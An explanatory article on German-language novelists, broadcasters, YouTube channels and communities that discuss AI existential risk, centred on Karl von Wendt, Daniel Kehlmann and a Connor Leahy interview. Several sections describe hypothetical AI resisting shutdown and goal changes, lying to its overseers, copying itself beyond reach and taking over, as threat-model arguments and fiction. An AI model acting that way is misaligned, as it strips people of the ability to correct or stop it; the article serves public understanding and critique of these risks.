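# German-language online media and communities on AI existential risk

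## What is AI existential risk, and who discusses it in German?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence wipes out humanity or severely and permanently damages its prospects. The German term for artificial intelligence is *Künstliche Intelligenz* (KI), and writers on the danger often speak of *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control). The people who discuss it in German include novelists, YouTubers, podcasters, newsletter writers and members of local groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Newspapers and broadcasters occasionally cover it. Most of the underlying ideas came from English-language authors, partly through translated books, as did the two public appeals that brought the subject to a mass audience in 2023.

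### The basic terms

In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in the German technology-assessment journal TATuP, interviewer Reinhard Heil and von Wendt use "existential risk" for events that would threaten the existence of all humanity or severely and lastingly restrict its potential to develop. Heil gives extreme climate change, bioterrorism and nuclear world war as other candidates. On this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one, but a plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

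Most popular accounts of AI existential risk involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Karl von Wendt, who earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes novels as Karl Olsberg, thinks AI could become dangerous before it reaches that level. He argues that a system might already be uncontrollable if it could make long-term plans and was extremely good at manipulating people or machines, even if it still couldn't do everyday tasks such as frying an egg.

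For von Wendt, an AI is "beyond control" if it makes decisions automatically and can thwart or get round every measure people use to correct or stop those decisions. It might be able to do this because it is more intelligent than they are, or because it has spread through technical infrastructure like a virus and nobody can remove it.

Loss of control would matter less if the system pursued the right goals. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend. German texts mostly keep the English word. Von Wendt offers *Zielangleichungs-Problem* ("goal-alignment problem") and admits that the translation is clumsy. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that leaves no loopholes. Suppose that people give a powerful AI an ambitious task and forget to mention the climate. More computing power helps with almost any task, so the system covers the planet with server farms and the planet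 heats up. Adding the climate to the instructions would fix only that omission. Von Wendt points out that nobody knew carbon dioxide was critical when industrialisation began, and the next forgotten variable may be equally unknown.

The usual argument is that such a system might not let people switch it off and try again because of what the literature calls instrumental goals, meaning aims that are useful for nearly any other aim. An AI that has been switched off can't reach its goal, so staying on is useful to it. If people change the goal, the old one goes unfulfilled, so resisting changes is useful too. Power and influence also help with almost any goal. The argument assumes that the system plans using a detailed model of the world that includes itself, but not that it is malicious or fears death.

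DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) lists four ways AI could go wrong, according to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The first is human malice, where somebody tells an AI to do harm. The others are a goal that people describe badly, a sub-goal that the AI picks for itself and pursues in harmful ways, and a kind of evolutionary pressure that leads AI systems to behave more selfishly, as animals do. Malice differs from the other three because the AI does what somebody wanted. Much of the German disagreement is about whether malice is the only danger worth worrying about.

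### Effective altruism and LessWrong

Two English-speaking communities did much to develop and spread these ideas. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that took shape around Oxford at the start of the 2010s. Its members try to do the most good they can with their time and money. Some of them concluded that preventing human extinction is one of the best ways to do this, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Many groups concerned with AI risk grew out of the movement.

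LessWrong is an English-language forum on reasoning and AI risk that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its users post long arguments and announcements. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, a user announced it the same day in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoping to move the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable.

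Effective altruism has been organised nationally in Germany since 2019. *Effective Altruism in German*, a dated list of posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, includes Alexander Herwix's plan for a German network from July of that year and Ekaterina Ilin's announcement of its launch, under the name NEAD, from November. A post about the country's local groups followed in August 2020, and the yearly strategies of the national organisation, EA Germany, start in January 2023. Local meetings probably began before the network, since it needed groups to connect. In Switzerland, a foundation in Basel was already using the movement's name by the mid-2010s. The list has no founding announcement for Austria, so the start there is harder to date. Groups meet in all three countries today.

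### The letter and the statement of 2023

Uncontrollable AI was long a subject for science fiction. According to Heil, politicians and journalists began to debate it too after the success of ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Two appeals in the spring of 2023 gave the debate a specific focus.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key players, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety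 rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked lawmakers for, among other things, new supervisory authorities, liability for damage that AI causes, and public money for safety research. They stated explicitly that they were not calling for a stop to AI development in general.

DW named Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Tesla chief Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The institute's count has since reached 31,810, but no pause followed.

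The institute offers the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in German. German speakers who did not read the English text therefore depended on journalists' accounts of it, which may have shifted the emphasis. The letter contains four questions, about propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. A German newspaper report, *Gruppe um Elon Musk*, put the last of these in its opening lines as the climax of a "dramatic warning". Later that year Budrich and Esser (2023), in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft*, an article in a journal on society, economy and politics, reduced the letter's fears to one: humans lose control, AI takes over, and humanity ends. Barbara Budrich, a publisher, and Jannik Esser, a computer science student, did not share that fear. In the cases they examined, from faked sources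 to disinformation campaigns, they found people using a powerful tool for their own interests, and no machine with interests of its own. Two texts can't represent the whole German press, but both presented a letter with several worries chiefly as a warning about lost control.

The second appeal left no room for such selection. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta, the company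 behind Facebook, signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio.

A few signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* held posts in the German-speaking countries. They include Angela Kane, vice president of the International Institute for Peace in Vienna and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Frank Hutter, professor of machine learning at Freiburg, who was on the list in late May 2023.

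It is harder to say what the signatories wanted done because, as DW remarked, the sentence did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. This was partly deliberate, since the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern and to show how many experts shared it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out a drawback of that breadth. Several industry leaders who had not signed the March letter signed the May statement, which no longer called for a pause. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement had even less nuance, but it contained no demands on Altman's company. The March letter is therefore better evidence of what some experts wanted governments and companies to do, while the May statement better shows how many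 prominent people took extinction seriously.

The statement quickly reached German-language media. *Existential risk*, an article on the German-based AI news site The Decoder, covered it on the day of its release. A day later, Graphic News published a ready-made news graphic, *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023), which put the number of signatories at about 350. In its headline, experts warn of the "obliteration of humanity". *Auslöschung*, the word translated here as "obliteration", is if anything more violent than the English "extinction", for which German also has the more sober *Aussterben*.

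### Where German speakers meet the subject

Outlets that cover AI risk differ in how much attention they give it and how they earn money. Dedicated outlets, such as von Wendt's blog KI-Risiken.de, have AI risk as their main subject. General outlets cover news, politics, science or culture, and occasionally AI risk. For example, the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* included the experts' warning among its current affairs documents, with a link to the English original. The heading begins *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist, könnte sie katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken* (2023), which means that more advanced AI could bring catastrophic or existential risks. Commercial AI channels, such as Everlast AI, a German YouTube channel with a consulting business attached, report on AI and also sell courses, consulting or tools.

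The distinction between general outlets and dedicated blogs matters when estimating reach. A large general outlet may have millions of readers, but few of them see its one article on extinction, while nearly everyone who visits a dedicated blog comes for the subject.

Some of the general outlets are public broadcasters, which are radio and television organisations with a legal duty to inform, educate and entertain, and with formal independence from the government. Most of their funding comes from a compulsory charge that nearly all households pay. The main ones are ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio in Germany, ORF in Austria and, for German-speaking Switzerland, SRF. DW (Deutsche Welle) instead broadcasts to audiences abroad, in German and many other languages, and is funded by German federal taxes.

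The *Feuilleton* is the culture section of a German-language newspaper. Like a British or American arts section, it reviews books, plays and exhibitions, but it also carries long essays in which writers and academics argue about politics, science and technology. In June 2000, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* filled pages of its Feuilleton with the letters of the newly decoded human genome. A debate about whether machines might end humanity can therefore appear there as easily as in the science or business pages, and the participants are often philosophers or novelists.

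### How many people speak German

Subscriber and view counts are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how large the audience could be. Germany had 83.5 million inhabitants in 2025, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Altersstruktur 2025 nach Altersklassen* (2026), which reproduces official statistics. osna.fm's *77 % of German Households Speak Only German at Home* reports that in the 2024 microcensus, a large official household survey, 77% of people in private households spoke only German at home and another 17% spoke it alongside another language. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 78 million people in Germany speak German at home.

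Austria had 9.2 million inhabitants at the start of 2026 (Statistics Austria, *Austria’s population grew only slightly in 2025*, 2026). If about nine in ten have German as a main language, Austria adds some 8 million German speakers. Switzerland has 9.1 million residents (Federal Statistical Office, *Population growth slowed slightly in 2025*, 2026), and German is a main language for 61% of the population, or about 5.6 million people (Federal Statistical Office, *Languages*, 2026).

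The sum is roughly 92 million. It is imprecise because the three countries measure language differently, and it excludes the many residents who speak another language at home but follow German media easily. The upper limit is the three countries' combined population of just under 102 million. The 92 million includes children. In Germany 18.6% of inhabitants are under 20, and if the same holds in Austria and Switzerland, about 75 million of the 92 million are 20 or older. A channel that reached 100,000 different adults would have reached about one in 750 of them.

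## Which novelists warn about AI, and what do they argue?

Two established German-language novelists have warned the public about AI. Karl von Wendt, who publishes as Karl Olsberg, fears an unstoppable system that destroys humanity's future. Daniel Kehlmann, a leading figure in contemporary German literature, worries mostly about AI's effects on work, art and democracy. A few other writers have used the same material in comedies or thrillers.

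### Karl von Wendt's route to the subject

Von Wendt comes from Bielefeld and lives in Hamburg. His 1988 doctorate was on expert systems, according to the International Literature Festival Berlin's *Karl Olsberg*, a short biography from his 2019 appearance there. Expert systems are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Today's AI learns from data instead, so his doctorate is evidence of long familiarity with the field more than of expertise in current systems, which von Wendt says people barely understand.

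Olsberg then went into business. *Karl Olsberg*, his author blurb at the online bookseller AbeBooks, mentions three start-ups, one of which the magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* named start-up of the year in 2000. It also credits him with more than 50 books and translations into ten languages.

Olsberg's first novel, *Das System* (2007), was about an AI out of control and became a national bestseller. In *Virtua*, an announcement on the EA Forum in early 2023, he called the novel "highly speculative science fiction" because at the time he had no idea how an AI could really escape control. Many of his later books, including *Rafael 2.0* (2011), *Delete* (2013), *Mirror* (2016) and *Boy in a White Room* (2017), deal with data networks, virtual realities and self-learning programs.

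Von Wendt used the EA Forum to announce *Virtua* (2023), which he thought was probably his most realistic AI novel. A psychologist named Daniel joins the Berlin subsidiary of a technology company that is racing to build the first AI with general human-level ability. The company's system, Virtua, seems to be ahead, and the management trusts it more than some of the staff do. Then a cyberattack appears to wipe out years of research, and the head of the safety team disappears. Von Wendt translated the book into English himself and thanked forum readers for their comments on the draft.

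He has kept writing about AI since. *Ein Fehler im System* ("an error in the system", 2024) is the last part of a trilogy set in Neopolis, a city with a ruthless elite and a destitute underclass. An AI called Pandora takes the side of the poor, and the hero, a gamer, doubts whether anyone can trust it.

Between *Das System* and *Virtua*, von Wendt joined the international community working on AI risk. In 2022 he took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams try out research on the subject, and afterwards he expected human-level AI much sooner than he had before. He proposed a project for the next camp to write "realistic and detailed failure stories", fictional accounts of how an AI might get out of control.

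One such story on LessWrong opens in 2026, when the race for human-level AI is nearly over and a company called MegaAI is among the leaders. It begins with a perfect virtual assistant and includes a chapter called "Takeover from within". After a comment from the American forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writers added several lines of dialogue to that chapter. Novelists don't usually revise a published scene in response to a reader's comment, but this plot is meant to explain how a disaster could happen, so readers can object to any step they don't believe. Such a story can show that a path to disaster has no obvious gap, but not how likely that path is.

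On the same site, von Wendt has argued with people who think the danger is overblown, including Yann LeCun and the researchers behind an initiative called AI Optimism. He also runs a blog and a YouTube channel for German readers. He told Heil in their 2024 interview that he sees himself as an *Aufklärer*, someone who informs the public, rather than an activist. *Virtua* has a long afterword about the real problem, but he would not call the novel educational material. He intends it to entertain, and perhaps to send a few readers to the blog.

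He also speaks in public, for instance at a discussion evening in Hamburg. The Berlin adult education centre vhs Spandau announced him for its free discussion series, *DonnersTALK*. PulseAugur's *German discussion series to tackle AI existential risks*, an AI-written summary of the announcement, describes him as a former McKinsey consultant who would argue that Germany does not take uncontrolled AI seriously enough. The programme listed pandemics, nuclear war and human disempowerment as possible outcomes.

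### From a badly built house to a lost future

The argument von Wendt set out for Heil starts from the everyday difficulty of getting somebody else to do what you want. Anyone who has hired a builder, he says, knows how hard it is to word an order so that the right house gets built. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, because one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent).

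Von Wendt sees three difficulties in hiring a builder: the client has to explain exactly what they want, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the agreed price, and the client has to check the work, although defects often take years to show. He expects all three to be worse with AI, because people understand it far less well than they understand each other and can't sue it for damages. If the AI is also cleverer than the client and good at lying, the client is in a very weak position.

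Von Wendt attributes the conflict to instrumental goals, since an AI lacks a builder's motive to cut corners to save money or effort. Heil asked whether an AI would first have to develop aims of its own. Von Wendt thinks it wouldn't, because almost any goal people give it leads to the same instrumental goals, and these clash with people's wish to stay in charge. He therefore considers a conflict of interest almost inevitable.

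The last step in von Wendt's argument is that losing the conflict would mean losing the future. Here he draws on Stuart Russell's idea of the forgotten variable. Heil brought up the best-known illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that is ordered to make paperclips and lets nobody stand in its way. Von Wendt concedes that the example is deliberately exaggerated, but he believes that even without being a superintelligence, he could describe a ruinous solution to almost any goal Heil might name.

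In September 2022 he had already put the case to scientists and politicians, in an English essay with four hypotheses:

1. Some kinds of AI are uncontrollable.
2. An uncontrollable AI with the wrong goal is an existential risk.
3. Nobody knows how to word its goal so as to rule out that risk with enough confidence.
4. Such an AI may be technically possible before 2040.

For the date, von Wendt drew on expert surveys, which on average gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI before 2040. He treated this as a lower bound, since an AI might be uncontrollable without matching people at everything. His conclusion holds only if all four hypotheses are true. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability is about 6%. That is much lower than von Wendt's alarm suggests, but still very high for the possible end of humanity.

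By early 2024 he had shortened his timeline, telling Heil that the critical phase might begin before the end of the decade. He pointed to Yoshua Bengio, who within a year had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 20–50 years to 5–20 years.

### Why he prefers AlphaFold

Von Wendt doesn't want to end AI research. His favourite system is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins from their chemical formula far better than people can and has helped medical research a great deal. He grants that somebody could misuse it to develop biological weapons, but he sees no danger that it will ever acquire instrumental goals.

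He thinks such specialised systems could solve nearly all scientific and social problems. General AI is more convenient, because one system does everything, and companies find it commercially attractive. He would still stop developing it and put the money into specialised AI, at least until people know how to control general AI. He therefore supports calls for a moratorium and welcomes anything that slows what he calls a "race across the minefield" between the big companies.

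Von Wendt's distinction between specialised and general AI may not separate safe systems from dangerous ones. When Heil asked whether systems built for a few tasks could also get out of control, von Wendt's examples included a military system that starts a world war. Such a system could be as specialised as AlphaFold. By his own account of the danger, AlphaFold seems safe because it answers a question and makes no long-term plans. A ban based on whether a system makes such plans would cover some specialised systems and might allow some general ones.

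Von Wendt was still pursuing the idea of a pause in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, Scientific American reported. According to von Wendt, Anthropic also argued that it could not pause alone because less cautious developers would carry on. His reply on LessWrong, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, considers such a unilateral pause.

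### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest step in the argument is from "this system has a goal" to "this system will fight people over it, and win". The comparison with a builder supports only the modest claim that an AI will often do something other than what its users meant. A bad builder may leave people with a damp cellar, but that is far from losing control of their town. The larger claim requires a system that keeps the same aim from task to task, resists correction, and has the means to succeed.

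Heil asked whether the present state of AI justified such thought experiments, or whether they belonged to science fiction. Von Wendt answered that the case rests on theory, not technology. The case therefore doesn't go out of date with each new model, but no existing model can confirm it either. Whether real systems resemble the planner in the theory is still a question about technology.

In 2024 he gave a partly reassuring answer to that question. He said GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were not yet agents in the relevant sense, because they didn't make long-term plans and systematically pursue them. That reason for thinking the danger distant no longer holds, because the leading models of 2026 do work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Anthropic also claimed in its June post that AI systems may soon design and build their own successors with little human input, which could increase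 the risk of losing control. The harder question of whether such systems have lasting aims they would defend is still open, since a system can plan very well for whatever its user currently wants without having any such aims.

In another, later LessWrong post, von Wendt supposes that people who talk to Claude or ChatGPT are really talking to a fictional persona, one of a nearly infinite number that the underlying model could adopt, and he asks what an evaluation of the AI then tests. If he is right, his earlier picture of a single planner with a single goal describes today's systems poorly. That would not be very reassuring, because good behaviour by one persona would be weak evidence of how the others would behave.

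In 2022 von Wendt complained that he knew of no project at any research institute in the EU on the risks of uncontrollable AI. From 2024 to 2025 Heil led one, funded by the German research ministry, at ITAS, the institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes a plan to review the literature, survey experts and then interview some of them about the German context. The project's list of publications includes the interview with von Wendt.

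*AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that often lacked support. Many of the papers compared machines with people, and a good number relied on consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would develop it. Almost none discussed the chips, investment, training data and server farms that any AI depends on. The papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing.

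Part of this criticism does not apply to von Wendt. His argument requires only a machine that can work out that it is part of its own plan, not a conscious one, and he also discusses the commercial race that drives development. The point about material limits is a more serious objection to his argument, because he says little about how an AI would keep its electricity and hardware if people tried to take them away. But authors' failure to discuss these limits does not prove that the limits would save anybody. The review also covers only English-language papers from two databases, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge earlier research that found that the debate took place mainly in blogs, books and commentaries.

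One of the few papers they praise is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI can improve itself at an ever faster rate. He points to slower growth in hardware and diminishing returns from research. Diminishing returns would matter less if AI did much of the research, which Anthropic now thinks may be close.

### Daniel Kehlmann's panic

Kehlmann was born in Munich in 1975, grew up in Vienna and lives in Berlin and New York. His novels include *Die Vermessung der Welt* (*Measuring the World*) and *Tyll*. In 2020, when hardly anyone outside the industry had access to a language model, he flew to San Francisco to try writing fiction with one. He and the program took turns adding sentences, but after two or three pages it froze or began to repeat itself. In 2021 he gave a talk in Germany about the experiment, and the talk appeared as a small book. Progress in AI soon made the book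 seem so outdated that he asked the publisher to withdraw it.

In July 2024 Kehlmann spoke at a cultural ceremony in the German Chancellery in Berlin. In *„Panik wäre angebrachter“*, a review of the volume of essays and speeches he published afterwards, Dietschreit (2025) recalls that Kehlmann thoroughly spoiled the audience's mood. Kehlmann said panic would be more fitting than the "relaxed calm" with which people watched a tsunami form on the horizon.

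As Dietschreit reports it, Kehlmann feared for the creative professions and for democracy. He warned that AI could take over people's work, exploit their needs, manufacture political opinions and even destroy societies, but he did not describe human extinction. Elsewhere in the volume he writes about the end of the world, but with causes other than AI. He calls Donald Trump a "monster" who could start a nuclear war at the push of a button, and writes of people who celebrate in beautiful houses while the sea level rises.

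Almost two years later, he had much the same fears. He described them in April 2026 in a discussion at Yale University, published that June as *AI and the Future of Writing* (Akhtar, Kehlmann and colleagues). He expected a profound upheaval in the labour market and terrifying amounts of disinformation. He was especially worried about artificial friends and romantic partners who know people intimately and tell them how to vote, and he thought AI might make new kinds of dictatorship possible. Competition from AI novelists hardly troubled him, because he thinks people go to art to hear from another human being, but he does expect novels to lose readers to artificial friends.

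Kehlmann then raised something "even bigger", saying that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, humanity will find out whether Kant or Nietzsche was right about morality. On Kehlmann's reading, Nietzsche held that the weak invented morality to talk the strong out of hurting them. Kant held that any reasoning being, whether human, angel or computer, will reach the same moral conclusions. If Kant was right, advanced AI will see that it should not kill people, lie to them or manipulate them. Kehlmann hopes and believes that Kant was right, and admits that this sometimes seems "our only chance".

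Kehlmann comes closest to von Wendt's subject when he hopes that a very intelligent machine would know what is right. Von Wendt considers this expectation a mistake, because intelligence and goals are independent and a brilliant system can pursue a stupid aim. Even if Kant is right that reason leads to moral conclusions, the AI would still have to act on them. That is uncertain, since humans can usually work out that they ought not to lie, but lie anyway.

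Kehlmann takes the possibility of deadly AI seriously, but most of the dangers he warns about could arise while the machines remain entirely under someone's control. It would therefore be wrong to count the Chancellery speech as support for von Wendt's warning.

### Comedy, thrillers and sales copy

Other German-language authors treat the theme more lightly. On 14 November 2023, Theresa Hannig gave a public lecture in Paderborn titled "'Nobody intends to destroy humanity', said the AI". It was part of Paderborn University's lecture series "Brave new world?", which dealt with AI, climate, war and loss of control. Germans would recognise the title's allusion to the East German leader Walter Ulbricht, who declared in June 1961 that nobody intended to build a wall, two months before the Berlin Wall went up. The joke makes fun of official reassurance, so it is closer to a warning about AI than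 to mockery of such warnings.

Thomas Frick's short stories are comic. *Thomas Frick*, the notice for a reading at a festival in Spandau, advertises nine absurd scenarios in which AI takes orders too literally. In one, a ship assigned to clean up the oceans concludes that humans are the worst environmental problem and starts to recycle them. Von Wendt makes the same point seriously with his server farms.

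Novelists who reject the warning outright are harder to find, perhaps because a writer who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to write a thriller about it.

### What a novelist gains and loses as a messenger

Kehlmann told the Chancellery audience that people have no adequate instinct for what is coming and do not really feel it. If that is the obstacle, novelists are well placed to help. Their bestsellers, books for teenagers and festival appearances also reach people who would never read a paper on AI safety. A researcher with the same message would probably not have been asked to speak at a government celebration of the arts.

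Theorists can write about "an AI" in the abstract, as those in Heil's review mostly did, but a novelist has to place it somewhere specific. In *Virtua* it belongs to a company with a Berlin office, impatient managers and a safety team whose head has gone missing. Readers get some of the social setting that Heil found lacking in the academic papers.

A novelist's warnings about AI are easily labelled science fiction. Heil asked von Wendt whether his worries belonged to that genre, and Bareis and colleagues begin their paper by remarking that takeover scenarios sound like the plot of a blockbuster. Von Wendt has sold novels with such plots since 2007, which invites that reaction whatever the quality of his arguments.

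Stories can also be too convincing, because each detail an author adds makes it less likely that events will unfold exactly that way, yet readers tend to find the detailed version more believable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped demonstrate this error, which is a reason to be careful with failure stories, including good ones. Von Wendt cites Kahneman for a different purpose, as a signatory of an appeal about AI risk who understood why people misjudge new and far-reaching dangers.

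Von Wendt understands why people suspect Elon Musk and Sam Altman of warning about AI for business reasons, but he asks critics such as the columnist Sascha Lobo to stop speculating about motives and address the arguments. The request is fair, and he could face the same suspicion himself, because alarm about AI also helps sell AI thrillers. The bookseller Schweitzer Online, on its page for *Neopolis*, the last book in his trilogy, introduces him as an "AI expert" with a frighteningly topical vision of the future. But he also offered free copies of the English *Virtua* to anyone on the EA Forum who asked.

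The bookseller Hugendubel goes further in its advertising for *KAI*, a novel by the Berlin writer and painter Raymond Unger. Under press comments, it attributes to the Center for AI Safety the claim that extinction through AI is, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, "the greatest threat to humanity". The center's 2023 statement did not rank the risks.

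## Which channels, podcasts and newsletters cover AI risk, and how many people do they reach?

Most of the German-language YouTube channels, podcasts and newsletters that cover AI existential risk focus mainly on other subjects, such as business, politics or the media. The clearest audience figure for a single item is about 37,000 views, for an interview on the commercial channel Everlast AI. Public radio and celebrity talk shows probably reach more people, but their hosts and guests tend to discuss warnings about existential risk as observers or reject them.

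### What subscriber counts, views and rankings measure

Few people unsubscribe from a YouTube channel when they lose interest, so an old channel can have many subscribers who no longer watch. Subscriber counts also leave out everyone who watches without subscribing.

View counts measure plays rather than people. Someone who returns to a long video three times may add three views, and a viewer who stops after a few minutes adds as much as one who watches to the end. Think with Google's *Trend Card Podcasts*, a sheet for advertisers, therefore lists subscribers and views of German podcast channels separately, both as of July 2025.

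Podcast audiences are harder to measure because people listen through many apps. Publishers usually count downloads, but an app may download every new episode whether or not anyone plays it. The charts on Apple Podcasts and Spotify rank podcasts but don't indicate how much their audiences differ in size. Recent activity also affects the charts, so a new show with a burst of followers can overtake an older one with a much larger audience.

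Adding up subscriber counts doesn't give the total audience, because one person may subscribe to several channels. Three channels with 100,000 subscribers each could have anywhere from 100,000 to 300,000 different subscribers in total. People who care about AI probably follow several channels, so the sum is likely to be well above the true figure. Subscribers and views can't be added to each other either, since a subscriber count measures accounts at a given moment and a view count measures events over weeks or years.

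Most of a general outlet's audience never encounters its few items on AI risk, so the ideal measure of reach would be how many different people watched or heard a particular item. Outlets almost never publish that figure, and the item's view count is the closest substitute.

In its *Impact Report Germany 2025*, YouTube counts more than 1,000 apparently German channels with over a million subscribers each. The count uses worldwide data, so the subscribers may live anywhere. Entertainment podcasts such as "Cafe Cringe" collect hundreds of thousands of views, according to Think with Google. An AI channel with 100,000 subscribers is a solid business by these standards, but it has less than a tenth as many subscribers as any channel in YouTube's count.

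### Video channels

Von Wendt runs the most obvious dedicated outlet, the YouTube channel that accompanies his blog. The channel carries his pen name and presents him as an author, so some subscribers may have come for his novels or children's books. Even an exact subscriber count would not show how many people follow him for his views on AI.

One of von Wendt's failure stories also exists as a video. It begins in open-source communities, where programmers build AI agents like AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two 2023 programs that had a language model set itself tasks and work through them. The agents become more goal-directed as people add abilities that language models lack. In the MegaAI story, the trouble starts at a leading company, whose management could in principle call a halt. Nobody has that power over a loose network of programmers, so the open-source scenario is harder to prevent with the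 moratorium he wants.

acTVism Munich is a non-profit media organisation that lives on donations and publishes in German and English. It has an "import programme" for material by outside journalists and activists that it thinks other media neglect. In October 2025 it used this programme for *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), an interview that the American journalist Lee Fang had published on YouTube a month earlier. Fang's guest was Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and is co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

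Soares argues that building superintelligent AI with today's methods would put humanity's existence at risk. He discusses cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody expected, the limits of present safety measures, and the changes he thinks the field urgently needs. At the start of the German transcript, acTVism Munich's *Forscher warnt* (2025), Fang calls the book "If they build it" instead of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares corrects him, and the correction matters because, if Soares is right, it makes no difference whether a careless company or a careful one builds the system first.

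Listing acTVism Munich among the groups that believe this would be wrong, because it attaches a note to imported videos saying that they do not necessarily reflect its own position. Its YouTube figures are also a poor guide to its audience, since by October 2025 it was moving away from the platform and asking viewers to subscribe elsewhere.

Kurzgesagt, an animation studio in Munich, has a far larger audience than either. Its 17-minute film *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) opens with the idea that humans rule the Earth without competition but are about to create something that may change that. Kurzgesagt also runs a German channel, but this film is in English and is watched all over the world, so its view count can't be used to estimate how many German speakers saw it.

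Like AI consultancies, Kurzgesagt earns money from the subject. Brilliant, an online learning company, sponsored the film. In the description, Kurzgesagt asks whether viewers are scared of an AI takeover and offers them a "Survival Kit for the Future" from its shop, warning that stocks are limited. Kurzgesagt has also received money from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation close to effective altruism.

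### A warning on a channel that sells AI

Everlast AI says it publishes weekly AI news, examples of practical use, tutorials, and interviews with the leading minds of the "AI revolution". Its profile on DEV Community, a site for programmers, links to a consulting business. The company also has a podcast, *KI REVOLUTION*, which it bills as a business podcast, according to My Podcast Data's *Analyze shared links from KI REVOLUTION*. Everlast Media, a consultancy for social media marketing and AI automation, is apparently behind the channel. It claims more than 1,500 clients in a job advertisement, *AI Video Creator Vollzeit (m/w/d)*.

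The channel's most notable item on existential risk is a 75-minute conversation in German with Connor Leahy. Leahy rebuilt OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 at 24, later co-founded the AI company Conjecture, and now works in the United States for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the ALARM") had 36,997 views when an online archive of interviews recorded the count.

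The archive dates the interview to 1 October 2025, but it must have taken place in mid-2026. Leahy and the interviewer discuss Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that came out in April and June 2026, and mention OpenAI's plans for "this fall". The 18 months that Leahy gives humanity in the headline would therefore end around the start of 2028, rather than in April 2027 as the archive's date implies.

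Leahy's argument starts from how little developers know about the AI they build. Engineers can calculate how much steel a bridge needs to withstand a given wind, but people who train an AI find out what it can do only afterwards. Sometimes they don't find out even then, because a system that seems unable to do something may manage it when the request is worded differently. Leahy compares this to neuroscience, where researchers can look at every part of a brain but can't read a thought. He expects AI to take over AI research soon, with each generation building a better one without human involvement. The end result would be more capable than all of humanity together, and people would depend on its goodwill as a dictator's subjects do.

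The interviewer asked why people couldn't just pull the plug on an AI. Leahy replied that nobody can pull the plug on Google either. Its programs run on many servers, its lawyers would sue, and its guards would stop anyone trying to enter the building. An AI that earned its owners a fortune would have the same protection, and it could also copy itself around the world. The comparison explains well why a private citizen couldn't stop a powerful AI, but it is less convincing about governments, which can change the law that protects Google. Leahy seems to accept this, since he wants governments to forbid even the attempt to build superintelligence, as they do with atomic bombs, and to check on one another. He thinks governments can still act now but won't be able to later.

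Leahy's first fear is that people would lose control once AI could do almost any job better than they can. He thinks this would happen well before mass death. The interviewer objected that earlier technologies had always created new jobs, and that a rich society could pay everyone a basic income. Leahy replied that nobody offers chimpanzees work, because humans can do anything useful that a chimpanzee can. On basic income, he asked how people would tax a superintelligence when governments already struggle to tax technology companies.

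The number in the headline is much less well supported than the reasoning. Everlast AI's description of the video says that "possibly" only 18 months remain until a point of no return, but the title omits "possibly". Leahy also revised his own estimates during the interview. Asked about a pause, he first put the chance that it would already be too late at 30 to 40%, then corrected this to 20%, then to between 10 and 20%, and settled on about 10%. Such figures reflect how worried he is rather than the result of a calculation.

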